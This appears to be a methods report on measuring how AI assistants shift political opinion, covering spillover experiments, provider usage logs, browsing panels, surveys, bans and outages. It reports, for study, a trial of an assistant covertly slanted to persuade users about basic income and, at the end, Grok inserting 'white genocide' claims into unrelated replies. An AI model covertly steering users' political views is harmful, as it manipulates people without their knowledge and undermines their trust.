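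The middle row provides a check on the model's assumption that each additional contact with the assistant adds the same amount, which makes the steps between rows equal here. In reality, the first friend to mention $40 might have all the effect, or people might ignore a claim until they have heard it from several friends. Either pattern would make the steps unequal. The model also leaves out longer chains, such as the niece telling a friend, which simulated opinion networks can include.

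These calculations don't use private messages. Researchers need to know who got the assistant, who belongs to which community, and what everyone thinks at the end. If people without the assistant change their opinions more in communities where more of their neighbours have it, the assistant caused that difference, because those communities were chosen at random. The effect may have travelled through a family chat, a phone call or an argument at dinner, but researchers don't need to know which.

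The method doesn't show which channel carried the effect, so researchers can't use it to predict whether, for example, a limit on forwarding messages would reduce the effect. They also have to record who belongs to which community, or who is close to whom, before the trial begins. If they record this later, the assistant could already have changed whom people talk to, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

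### What it costs

Real communities are seldom as self-contained as those in the example. Towns are easy to randomize, but people message relatives and friends all over the country. If only half of people's contacts were inside their own community, the community trial's estimate would be 0.044 instead of 0.050.

A second difficulty is that people who know each other are already alike. Taylor and Eckles (2017) explain in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* that people choose friends who resemble them, a tendency called *homophily*, and that friends also live through the same events, such as a local advertising campaign. If researchers only observed that ChatGPT users and their friends think alike, they couldn't attribute the similarity to ChatGPT.

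Randomization removes that bias, but the similarity still makes a community trial less precise. If everyone in a town thinks much the same, surveying a hundredth person adds little to what the first 99 said. The standard correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of people surveyed in each community and *ρ* (rho) is the share of the variation in answers that lies between communities. With 100 people surveyed in each town and a *ρ* of just 0.02, the trial needs about three times as many people.

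The UBI trial gives a rough idea of the sample sizes needed. With 2,566 people in its final survey, it could reliably detect an effect of about 0.05 SD, the size of the difference in the community example. A similar trial that randomized towns would need about 7,600 people for the same precision. Measuring *s* on its own would take far more, because the difference between people without the assistant in the top and bottom rows is only 0.0128 SD. Detecting it would take about 40,000 people if neighbours were no more alike than strangers, and about 120,000 after correcting for their similarity.

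Researchers would also have to give the assistant to a large share of each community. If fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited enrolled, as in the UBI trial, hardly anyone in Ruth's town would have a friend in the trial, and there would be almost no spillover to measure.

Taylor and Eckles also raise an ethical problem. A treatment that spreads through a network can harm people outside the treated group. Ruth could agree to join a trial of a slanted assistant and then repeat its arguments to her niece, who never agreed to take part.

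### Two voters in one house

Researchers can measure spillover within a household of two instead of treating a whole town. Nickerson (2008), in *Is Voting Contagious?*, did this in two experiments. Canvassers visited homes with two registered voters, and whoever opened the door heard either an appeal to vote or, as a placebo, an appeal to recycle. Nickerson then compared the two groups' turnout among the people who had not come to the door.

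The recycling appeal serves as a placebo to avoid selection bias. Households where somebody answers the door may vote more than households where nobody does, but here both groups contain only households where somebody answered, so the only systematic difference between them is which appeal they heard. In both experiments, about 60% of the effect on the person at the door carried over to the other voter in the house.

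One criticism is that the second person in the household may have overheard the canvasser. *How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels within Households and Families* (Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Mrs. Jones listening in the hall when Mr. Jones opens the door. The canvasser would then have persuaded her directly, and her husband's decision to vote would not have influenced her. To avoid this problem, the researchers sent reminders to young Danish voters by text message, which other people at home were unlikely to see. Official voter lists showed who had voted, and Denmark's population register showed who lived with whom. The table covers recipients who shared a home with others.

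| | 2013 municipal elections | 2014 European elections |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on turnout among recipients | 1.87 points | 0.67 points |
| Effect on turnout among the people they lived with | 0.66 points | 0.23 points |
| Share passed on | 27% | 39% |
| Standard error of that share | 23 points | 59 points |

(The shares are not exact ratios of the first two rows, because households with two other voters count for more in them.)

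Neither effect on housemates is distinguishable from zero, even though the second trial had data on about 85,000 of them. The 27% is compatible with any true share from about −20% to 70%, which includes both no spillover and Nickerson's 60%. The Danish trials therefore don't show whether overhearing inflated his figure. Bhatti and colleagues argue that even a sceptic should become more confident that spillover exists, but acknowledge that their data don't establish it. They also cite an American experiment with mailed appeals that found a share slightly above half of Nickerson's, and no spillover between households.

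Overhearing matters less when the goal is to measure how much difference the canvasser made than when it is to learn whether voting itself is contagious. Bhatti and colleagues note that Nickerson's design still gives an unbiased estimate of the combined effect on the other person, however it reached them. Likewise, if Ruth's husband reads the assistant's answer over her shoulder and changes his mind, that is part of the assistant's influence.

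Living together seemed to matter more than being related. In the 2013 trial, parents who lived with a young voter were about 1 percentage point more likely to vote if that voter had received the text, although this estimate was also too imprecise to rule out zero. For parents who lived elsewhere, the estimate was 0.02 points. This may be partly because people who live together often go to the polls together. In a survey of more than 4,000 Danish voters, about 60% had gone to the polling station with another voter, usually a family member from the same household.

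The turnout figures may overstate how far an opinion would spread, because turnout can also spread through shared rides to the polling station. They could also understate it, because people can argue about a tax for weeks. *All in the family*, an experiment on British households, offers some evidence that discussion matters. A campaign's contact with one partner had a larger effect on the other's turnout when the two supported different parties, which suggests that they had discussed it. But discussion doesn't necessarily bring the opinions of people who disagree closer together. Ruth's brother, for example, might hear about the $40 and become more opposed.

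To study assistants, the household design would be much cheaper than randomizing towns. Researchers could recruit couples, give the assistant to one partner chosen at random, and survey both. But the effect on the second partner would be small. If opinions about UBI carried over at Nickerson's rate, an effect of 0.034 SD on the user would become 0.020 SD for the partner. At a rate of about 30%, it would be 0.010 SD, which would take some 65,000 people to detect, by the earlier calculation for the UBI trial.

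### Facebook's election-day message

A much larger spillover experiment ran on Facebook on November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) report it in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. About 60 million adults saw a reminder to vote at the top of their News Feed, with an "I Voted" button and the faces of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,044 saw the reminder without the faces, and 613,096 saw no reminder. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records to find out who had actually voted.

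The reminder with faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points (standard error 0.17). Without the faces, the estimated effect was 0.00 points (standard error 0.28).

To measure spillover, Bond and colleagues looked at each user's close friends, counting a friendship as close if it ranked in the top fifth for interaction on the site. The average user had about ten close friends. For each one who had seen the reminder with faces, the user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Other friends had no detectable effect on voting. Bond and colleagues estimated that, across all the voters they could have matched with complete records, the reminder produced about 60,000 extra votes from people who saw it and another 280,000 from their close friends.

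Bond and colleagues think it plausible that conversations at work or over dinner account for some of the effect on friends. Facebook had no record of such conversations, but the estimate doesn't depend on whether they contributed, because Facebook randomized who saw the reminder and election authorities recorded who voted.

The figure of 280,000 is much less certain than it looks. To see what chance could produce, the researchers kept the friendships as they were and randomly reassigned who had seen the reminder. In 95% of these reshuffles, the apparent effect per close friend was between −0.181 and 0.174 points, so the actual result of 0.224 is not far outside what chance usually produces. If the uncertainty around 0.224 is about as wide as that range, the number of indirect votes could be between about 55,000 and 500,000.

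The statistician Andrew Gelman was sceptical for a similar reason. In National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*, he said that searching for small, statistically significant effects can turn up all sorts of things "that might not replicate". Nickerson, in the same article, found the result hard to interpret but called it the best available estimate of how online advertising could change offline behaviour. The article says a third of users were matched to voting records, but the share was about a tenth by the paper's own numbers.

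*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a second experiment that replicated the result in a weaker form. It took place on the day of the 2012 presidential election, with 15 million users matched to voting records. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to receive the messages and 73.91% among those assigned to receive none, a difference that chance could explain. After adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, the estimated effect was 0.24 percentage points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44. Each close friend assigned to see the reminder added about 0.10 points, which was outside the range of 99% of random reshuffles of the data. The estimated totals were about 90,000 additional votes from the direct effect and 180,000 through close friends.

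Jones and colleagues conclude that indirect effects make up most of the impact of such messages. This conclusion depends partly on how they define close friends, which were the top fifth of friendships in 2010 (about ten per user) and the top tenth in 2012 (about five). Per friend, the indirect effect was smaller than the direct effect in both years (57% of it in 2010 and 42% in 2012), and it became larger only when multiplied by the number of friends.

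The 2012 trial also tested the effect of the reminder separately from that of the stories Facebook showed people about friends who had reported voting. Seeing those stories raised turnout by an estimated 0.10 points, but the interval, from −0.06 to 0.26, includes zero. So it is unclear how much of the reminder's effect on friends came through Facebook's feed and how much through conversation.

The reshuffling method is exact only if the reminder affected nobody, because only then would everyone have voted the same way under any assignment. If the reminder affected the people who saw it, a different assignment would have changed their votes, and nobody knows how. Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, solve this by choosing a set of people to study, keeping their assignments fixed, and reshuffling everyone else's. If there is no spillover, this can't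 change the outcomes of the people under study. The correction probably makes little difference for an effect as small as Facebook's, but an assistant may have a much larger effect on its own users.

Detecting an effect doesn't tell us its size either. *Estimation of Monotone Treatment Effects in Network Experiments* (2014), which uses the 2010 experiment as an example, points out that the usual methods for estimating an effect assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. That assumption is false in a spillover study.

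Facebook's users didn't know they were in an experiment, and some scholars objected that the researchers had manipulated them without consent and intruded on their privacy. In *Commentary to 'Turning Virtual Public Spaces into Laboratories'*, Tunick shares those worries about large data studies in general but doesn't think this one was wrong on either ground. A reminder to vote is easier to defend than an assistant with a hidden political slant would be.

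### Cutting off the messages instead

Researchers can also reduce what people receive through private messages. In *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues had some WhatsApp users give up images and videos on the app for several weeks before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Those users saw fewer false rumours, but this had limited effects on their beliefs and on political polarization. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to several countries.

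Such a trial measures part of the model's *s*, because it reduces what one person receives while her contacts carry on as before. The Brazilian result is some evidence that *s* is small for that kind of content. But participants could still read text messages, and the people around them still saw the images and could describe them. Beliefs formed before the trial might also take longer than a few weeks to fade. A trial that cut off whole families or towns might find a larger effect.

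This approach is hard to apply to assistants. People can switch off images, but no setting can pick out messages that began with an assistant, and Ruth's $40 looks like any other figure in the family chat. Researchers would have to get people to stop using the assistant, as in the trial that paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks, and then survey those users' friends and families as well.

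## Usage records, browsing panels and surveys

The experiments described so far show how much an assistant's output can change a person's opinion. To estimate the effect on a whole country, an evaluator also needs the *exposure rate*, which is the share of people, or of conversations, in which the content under study appears. Providers can calculate it from their logs. Outsiders can estimate it by recording volunteers' browsing or by surveying people. In late September 2026, about one in 200 US conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, was about elections, and the share rose to more than one in 20 on Election Day. It is much less clear how many people had those conversations.

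### Counting conversations that nobody reads

Anthropic has Claude read users' conversations with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, because staff could not read hundreds of thousands of conversations and most users would not want staff to read them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how the tool works.

A researcher writes a fixed set of questions about each conversation, such as "What does the user want to find out?" or "Does the user ask for a recommendation?" Claude answers them for every conversation in a random sample. Software tallies the yes/no and numerical answers and groups open-ended answers with similar meanings. Claude names and briefly describes each group, and the software then drops or merges any group with too few conversations or accounts. The researcher receives only the descriptions and the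 counts. Ruth's conversation might become one of 900 in a group called "Understanding local tax measures", and nobody at Anthropic would see her question.

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers checked the groups by hand and found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly match their group's description. The check covered only questions about a conversation's topic, and Anthropic warns against citing the figure for questions about how the assistant behaved or how the user felt. The same warning would apply to questions about whether the assistant influenced the user.

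Claude also answers questions that a conversation gives it no basis for answering. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might conclude that someone who asked for book recommendations prefers sitting down and therefore dislikes running. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them, so they need to allow the answer "nothing notable". The descriptions also tend to exaggerate problems, partly because the tool's instructions favour naming harms clearly. For example, a conversation in which the assistant agreed with the user may be grouped under "uncritical sycophancy".

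The sizes of the groups are unreliable too. Two runs on the same conversations produce different groups. Each conversation also goes into only one group, although about 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics. A conversation that starts with a recipe and moves on to the library tax may count only under cooking. Anthropic recommends using questions with fixed answers to measure how common something is.

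Even those counts can be wrong when the thing counted is very rare. Suppose users ask for a voting recommendation in 25 of 250,000 sampled conversations, and Claude wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. That adds about 25 false cases, which roughly doubles the count.

### How often politics comes up

The main figures for the midterms come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Both cover US conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer product.

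| Share of conversations | September 21–27 | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Touching on politics (in September, also public policy and social issues) | 5.75% | About 10% |
| About elections or voting | 0.51% | More than 5% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | About 0.01% | – |

The September sample contained 250,000 conversations, so 0.51% is about 1,275 of them, with a sampling error of only about 0.03 percentage points either way. The 0.01% figure is much less certain. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026), it is the upper end of Anthropic's 95% interval. If that upper end is 25 conversations, the sample probably contained only about 15.

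The definition of politics matters more than sampling error. The broad category, which includes following the news, researching public policy and dealing with government services, is eleven times as large as the category for elections and voting. An evaluator studying a slanted assistant might want the broad figure, because a slant could appear in an answer about rent control at any time of year. The narrow figure is more suitable for studying influence on votes.

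*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Free Systems, uses a different dataset, the April and May totals from Anthropic's public Economic Index. About half a percent of US conversations were mainly about "politics and public record", which ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. The similarity to Anthropic's 0.51% is partly a coincidence, because the Free Systems category isn't limited to elections and the two figures cover different months.

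Only 3% of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation and more than a fifth in an analysis or summary. The newsletter concludes that people are not yet getting political advice from AI. That fairly describes what people ask for, but it is weak evidence about influence. Ruth's assistant told her what the tax would cost and listed arguments on each side, so her conversation would be among the 97% without advice. Yet supplying information was the main way models persuaded people in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

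Free Systems also measured how much an election increases political use. Eight of the states that held congressional primaries in May had enough conversations for Anthropic to publish figures for both April and May. In those states, the share of conversations about politics rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, an increase of about 25%. In 22 states with later primaries, the share barely changed. Comparing the two groups puts the increase at about 20%. Because eight states is a small sample, the analysts repeated the comparison for 210 topics, and only two rose more than politics. The true increase may be larger, because Google searches about the primaries were already up in April in the states that voted in May.

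From these results, Free Systems projected that politics would reach about 0.7% of Claude conversations in the autumn. On Election Day, elections alone made up more than 5%. Election Day is bound to be higher than an average over weeks, but the gap shows how sharply political use peaks. In 2024, election-related activity was under 0.5% of all Claude use and just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, which summarizes an earlier Anthropic report.

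The timing of these conversations matters because persuasion fades. In the pilot by Velez and colleagues, an effect of 0.17 SD shrank to 0.03 SD after nine weeks. The effect of a conversation on the morning of the vote has little time to fade, and a September sample would miss nearly all such conversations.

Use also varied by type of contest. Most people wanted information, but Anthropic reports that people asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help weighing the options or deciding. Voters tend to know little about these contests, and the largest effect in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues was on a ballot measure. An average over all election conversations could therefore understate the influence on votes like Ruth's.

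### Little is public about politics on ChatGPT

Most Americans who talk to AI about politics use assistants other than Claude. In three surveys by the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos in March and April 2026, 3.0–4.4% of US adults said they had used Claude in the past week. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, based on a commercial panel of AI users' conversations, found that 70–85% of those who asked about the two main parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT. The panel showed about 650,000 prompts a week about the parties in August and about 40,000 about the midterms. These are counts of prompts, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's percentages.

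No comparable share for ChatGPT seems to be public. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) tracks use from July 2024 to September 2026, but only by broad topics such as writing and technical help. An earlier study of 1.58 million messages, summarized in *What ChatGPT Users Want*, classed 28.3% as seeking guidance and 21.3% as seeking information. Ruth's question about the tax could fit either category. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes what the company did to direct voters to reliable sources, but does not report how many asked about voting.

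OpenAI could probably produce the figure, since it has published such numbers for health. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports both the number of people asking and the number of messages about health insurance, which is nearly 2 million a week.

The nearest substitute is the platform that Velez and colleagues built. About 0.7% of conversations there concerned the midterms during the eight-week trial, which is close to the 0.51% for Claude, although the participants were registered voters whom the researchers paid to keep using it.

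If OpenAI did publish a share, it would probably be a share of messages, the unit in its other statistics, while Anthropic counts conversations. A topic that people discuss at length makes up a larger share of messages than of conversations. Both shares also depend on how much people use the product for other things. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that work-related use of consumer ChatGPT declined steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. If 5 of 1,000 conversations are about elections and 200 work conversations move to another product, the election share rises from 0.5% to 0.63%, even though the number of election conversations stays the same.

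### From conversations to people

A topic can make up a small share of conversations and still come up for a large share of users. Suppose 0.51% of conversations are about elections and each user has 80 conversations over a few months. If the topic were spread evenly, each conversation would have a 99.49% chance of being about something else, and the chance that all 80 were would be 0.9949^80, or about 66%. About 34% of users would therefore have at least one conversation about elections.

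If the people who discuss elections have eight such conversations each, only 51 users, or 5%, discuss elections at all. At the extremes, five people could talk about nothing else, or 408 people could have one such conversation each. The same 0.51% of conversations could therefore come from anywhere between 0.5% and 41% of users.

In the trial of hidden persuasion on universal basic income (UBI), participants' use of the assistant was far from even. The 1,422 participants with the slanted assistant had 92,308 conversations, an average of about 65 each, and the assistant mentioned UBI in 3.4% of them. If every participant had had 65 conversations, each with a 3.4% chance of a mention, 89% would have seen at least one. Only 60% did, because some people talked to the assistant more than others and gave it more opportunities to bring up UBI.

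Survey results look less contradictory in this light. Pew's finding that 8% of adults used chatbots for election information seems far too high beside 0.51% of conversations. But about half of adults have ever used a chatbot, so the 8% is about a sixth of them. In the example, a sixth of users would be about 167 people with two or three election conversations each, which is quite believable. (Claude's users may differ from other chatbot users, so this shows only that the two figures can both be right.)

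It matters which pattern is true, because reaching one person eight times may do much less than reaching eight people once. The UBI trial found no sign that people with more opportunities to be persuaded changed their views more, though it could have missed a modest difference. Velez and colleagues also expect the people who raise politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged and the hardest to persuade. If so, a topic concentrated among a few users reaches the people it influences least.

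A provider could measure the share of users who have at least one conversation about elections in a given month by sampling users instead of conversations. Anthropic's tool already counts accounts to enforce its minimum group size. Linking all of a person's conversations would carry more privacy risk than classifying each one separately, but the result could still be a single percentage.

### Outside researchers with their own questions

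Until 2026, outsiders could use the totals that AI companies chose to publish, or public collections of conversations that lean toward casual use. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic let three outside groups write their own questions for Insights: a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

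The researchers never saw a conversation. Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work for user privacy, for information that would help people break its rules, for its own confidential information and for accuracy. Otherwise the researchers could publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient for the company. Anthropic paid for the analysis, chose research groups it already knew, and had the final say on which results to hand over. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study, and gave a reason each time. In cases of misuse, it withheld only descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then tried for two weeks to identify users from the results, and failed.

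In early findings, the Stanford group reported that more than half of conversations involved people handing over tasks with real consequences, such as ones that affect others or are hard to undo. They most often wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal and financial questions. In nearly three-quarters of conversations the user set the direction, and users usually adapted Claude's output instead of copying it. This suggests that searching for an assistant's exact wording would miss much of its influence. But Claude judged whether users had adapted its output from the conversation alone, which ends before they send an email or talk to someone.

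The Oxford group found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and that they pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. It is unclear which caused which, because cheerful users may also get warmer replies. METR's early results suggest that coding tools save more time with newer models.

None of the three groups set out to study political opinion, but one of them could use the same arrangement to do so. It might count how often users state a view on a ballot measure before the assistant has written anything about it. That would help separate opinions people brought to the conversation from opinions they might have formed there.

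A weakness of this arrangement is that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and nobody can read the conversations to check. Anthropic's researchers deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could test theirs only on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic discarded the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected a wording error.

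Each study also draws a new random sample from its own period, so the researchers can't follow the same people over time. They could learn that users in May supported a tax more than users in April did, but not whether any individual had changed her mind.

### What browsing panels can see

Browsing panels follow the same people across many websites, and researchers can use them without a provider's permission. Panels are especially useful for studying AI search, because people often read AI summaries without choosing to use AI.

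Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had installed tracking software. About 18% of their 68,879 Google searches produced an AI Overview, Google's machine-written summary. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only about 1% of visits, so most people who relied on a summary did not check it.

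Longer searches and questions are more likely to produce summaries, so pages with summaries differ from other pages in other ways too. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for this and for differences between panelists, and the gaps remained, but they do not claim that the summaries caused the gaps. The software logged the address of each search page, and the researchers loaded those pages again on April 10 and 11 to see whether a summary appeared. Some people may have seen a different summary in March, or none.

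A randomized experiment can check the panel estimate, as the lift studies did for advertising. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. The simple comparison in the Pew panel implies a reduction of 47%. The two studies cover different people and periods, but the panel estimate was off by much less than most estimates from ad exposure records, perhaps partly because the effect is large and existing differences between groups distort it less.

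For political topics, 900 people is too few. If elections made up half a percent of searches, as they did of Claude conversations in September, the panel's month of data would include about 340 election searches, about 60 of them with a summary. The real number with a summary might be lower. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got a summary for 13.7% of them, but for a markedly smaller share on politically sensitive topics. Summaries appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and only 9.5% of the rest, so someone who types "what would the library tax cost me" is much more likely to see one than someone who types "library tax".

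Xu and colleagues also compared the summaries with the pages they cited. Of 98,020 separate claims, the cited pages contradicted about 4%, and another 7% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. To estimate how many people read a false claim about an election, an evaluator needs both an audit like this of what Google shows and a panel that records who sees it. These methods do not measure how many readers believed the claim.

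### Errors in what people report

Surveys can cover every assistant at once, include people who never use one, and ask about opinions. But they depend on people knowing and reporting what they did. People's reports of their media use generally agree only loosely with automatic records. People estimate instead of counting, and they forget brief or routine use. They also tend to over-report things they feel they should do, such as following the news, and to under-report things that embarrass them.

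These errors matter most when the percentage being measured is small. Suppose that 6% of adults used a chatbot for election information and nine in ten of them report it, which gives 5.4%. Suppose also that 3% of everybody else wrongly answers yes, perhaps because they used a chatbot for something else or confused it with an ordinary search, which adds 2.8 points. The survey estimate is then about 8%, which is not far from the true 6%, but about a third of the people counted as users never used a chatbot for election information.

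The mistake becomes more serious if researchers use those answers to look for an effect. If using a chatbot raised support for the library tax by 6 points and users were otherwise the same as everyone else, the survey would show a gap of only 3.9 points, because a third of its "users" had no exposure. If the people who wrongly answer yes are also unusually interested in politics, their existing views would also distort the gap, in an unpredictable direction.

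Changing the survey questions can reduce some of these errors. People remember yesterday better than the past year, and a question that names specific products is less confusing than one about "AI". Researchers could also ask volunteers to share their chat histories along with their answers, to check how closely their reported use matches their actual use. People who agree to this may be unusual, as may those who donate WhatsApp chats.

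### After the conversation ends

Each of these sources would record something different about Ruth's evening. If she had used Claude, Anthropic's tool would add one to its count of conversations about ballot measures. A survey would record that she used a chatbot for election information and how she said she voted. If she had searched Google instead, a browsing panel would show that she saw a summary and closed her browser.

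Ruth might have closed it because she had her answer, gave up, or decided to ask her brother. None of these sources records the message she sent to the family chat the next day, or her niece's vote. They also don't show how Ruth would have voted if she had never asked, and comparing her with people who didn't ask would bring back selection bias.

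## Outages, bans, model changes and the spread of AI wording

When a regulator blocks ChatGPT in one country, a server fails, or a company launches a tool in some places before others, researchers can compare people who have an assistant with people who don't. Economists and computer scientists have used such events to study programming, share trading and petitions, but they didn't ask people for their opinions. Other researchers found that after ChatGPT's release, podcast speakers made more use of words that ChatGPT uses especially often. This suggests that assistants influence how people talk, but it is much weaker evidence that they influence what people think.

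### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose a court blocks AI assistants in Ruth's state for a month, and support for library taxes there falls from 52% to 49%. In a neighbouring state that kept its assistants, support falls from 50% to 49%. Support fell 2 points more in Ruth's state, and researchers would attribute those 2 points to the loss of the assistants. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, compares changes in support, so the two states don't need to start at the same level.

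The comparison assumes that the two states would have changed by the same amount without the block. Nobody can check this assumption, called *parallel trends*, directly, so researchers check whether the two states moved together in earlier months. They also run placebo tests, which pretend the block began earlier and see whether the method finds an effect that can't exist, and they repeat the analysis with other comparison states. These checks can reveal that the states were already changing at different rates, but they would miss another influence that began in the same week as the block, such as a newspaper series on wasteful libraries.

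### Italy's ban

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy until late April. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied the effect on programmers by comparing Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with users in Austria, France and Spain. The sample included more than 36,000 people. They looked at only four working days before the ban and four after it began, because Easter followed.

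The ban had no detectable effect on overall output. On a typical day, 23% of users did some productive work on the site, and the ban raised that share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. The study could therefore reliably detect only effects of about 2 points or more, a tenth of normal activity. Less experienced programmers seemed to do slightly more work without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Two placebo tests, set just before the ban and before Easter 2022, found no similar pattern.

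However, the conclusions depended heavily on the analysis. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a sizable but short-lived drop in output.

Many Italians probably got around the ban. Google searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's country, jumped in the days after it, and so did use of the anonymity network Tor. Other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant, still worked. The study therefore estimates the effect of losing official access to ChatGPT, which is probably smaller than the effect of losing ChatGPT entirely.

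Other researchers used the ban to study different outcomes. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italian programmers with French and Portuguese ones before, during and after the ban, including whether they acquired new skills. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. None of these studies measured opinion.

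### Outages and share trading

Users have less time to find a way around an outage than a ban. Outages usually affect everyone at once, so researchers compare different times rather than different places. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that US share trading fell during ChatGPT outages. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports that the study used eight outages in 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, and that trading volume fell by roughly 10%. The drop began about half an hour into an outage and was larger for companies with news that day. This suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders.

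*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) extended the method to 21 outages in 2023 and 2024. It compared trading in each share during every five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same share at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Trading by private investors fell by 5.6%.

Busy news days probably don't explain why trading fell during ChatGPT outages. Heavy news might overload ChatGPT, but it would normally increase trading. The result in He's study also held after leaving out days with company news or major economic announcements.

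Measures of disagreement between investors rose during the outages, so He calls ChatGPT a "belief homogenizer". These measures come from trading volume, on the theory that people trade more when they disagree about what a share is worth. The data didn't include what investors believed, what they asked ChatGPT or which of them used it. The two teams also disagree about whether ChatGPT helps. Cheng and colleagues found that trading with AI made share prices more informative in the long run, while He found that it led private investors to overreact together. A third paper, *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025), used outages to test whether AI improved hedge funds' returns, and it didn't measure opinion either.

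### Why a short outage can't reveal a slow effect

Outages can help measure AI's immediate effects on behavior. For example, a trader who can't ask ChatGPT about a company's results may not trade that afternoon, and the drop in trading would appear in the exchange's records. Outages are less useful for studying opinions formed over months, because those don't disappear when a server is down for two hours.

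In the pilot by Velez and colleagues, the effect on opinion halved about every four weeks, which gives a rough idea of how quickly such effects fade. If regular use of an assistant keeps a person's opinion 0.05 SD away from where it would otherwise be, with new conversations replacing what fades, a two-hour outage would remove only about 0.2% of that effect. That is about 0.0001 SD, too small for any survey to detect.

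A four-week ban would remove half the effect, or 0.025 SD. By the formula used earlier for advertising, detecting that would take about 25,000 users in each country. If researchers surveyed the general public and only one person in ten used the assistant, the average change would be 0.0025 SD, requiring about 2.5 million people in each country. Italy's ban was long enough to reveal part of a slow effect on opinion, but ordinary opinion polls would have been far too small to detect it.

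An outage could still reveal something about how AI assistants influence decisions that people can't postpone. If ChatGPT failed on the morning of an election, some voters would have to choose without it and couldn't change their ballots when it came back.

### A launch that reached Australia late

In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used that gap to measure the tool's effect.

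The researchers tested the parallel-trends assumption in several ways. Petitions in Australia and the other three countries followed similar trends before the launch and again once Australia had the tool. General AI use before the launch was also similar in Australia and the other countries. Because anything unusual in Australia during those weeks could look like an effect of the tool, they repeated the analysis with New Zealand and India added as comparison countries and got consistent results.

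The tool lengthened the median petition by 54 words, or 49%, and made petitions more varied in vocabulary but more similar to one another. Independent raters also found petitions written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive. But the petitions did no better with the public. The estimated change in the share that received a comment within 30 days was −2.5 percentage points, with an interval from −6.4 to 1.3.

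Corpus and colleagues measured whether people responded to petitions, not whether reading one changed anyone's view of its cause. Still, the result is a warning against treating a change in text as a change in its readers. (A company could also choose at random who gets a new feature first, which would remove the need to assume parallel trends.)

### Grok's replies about South Africa

A change in a model's behaviour can also be a natural experiment. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things, such as baseball and video games. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change made at 3:15 that morning, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). These replies seemed to have stopped by the next day.

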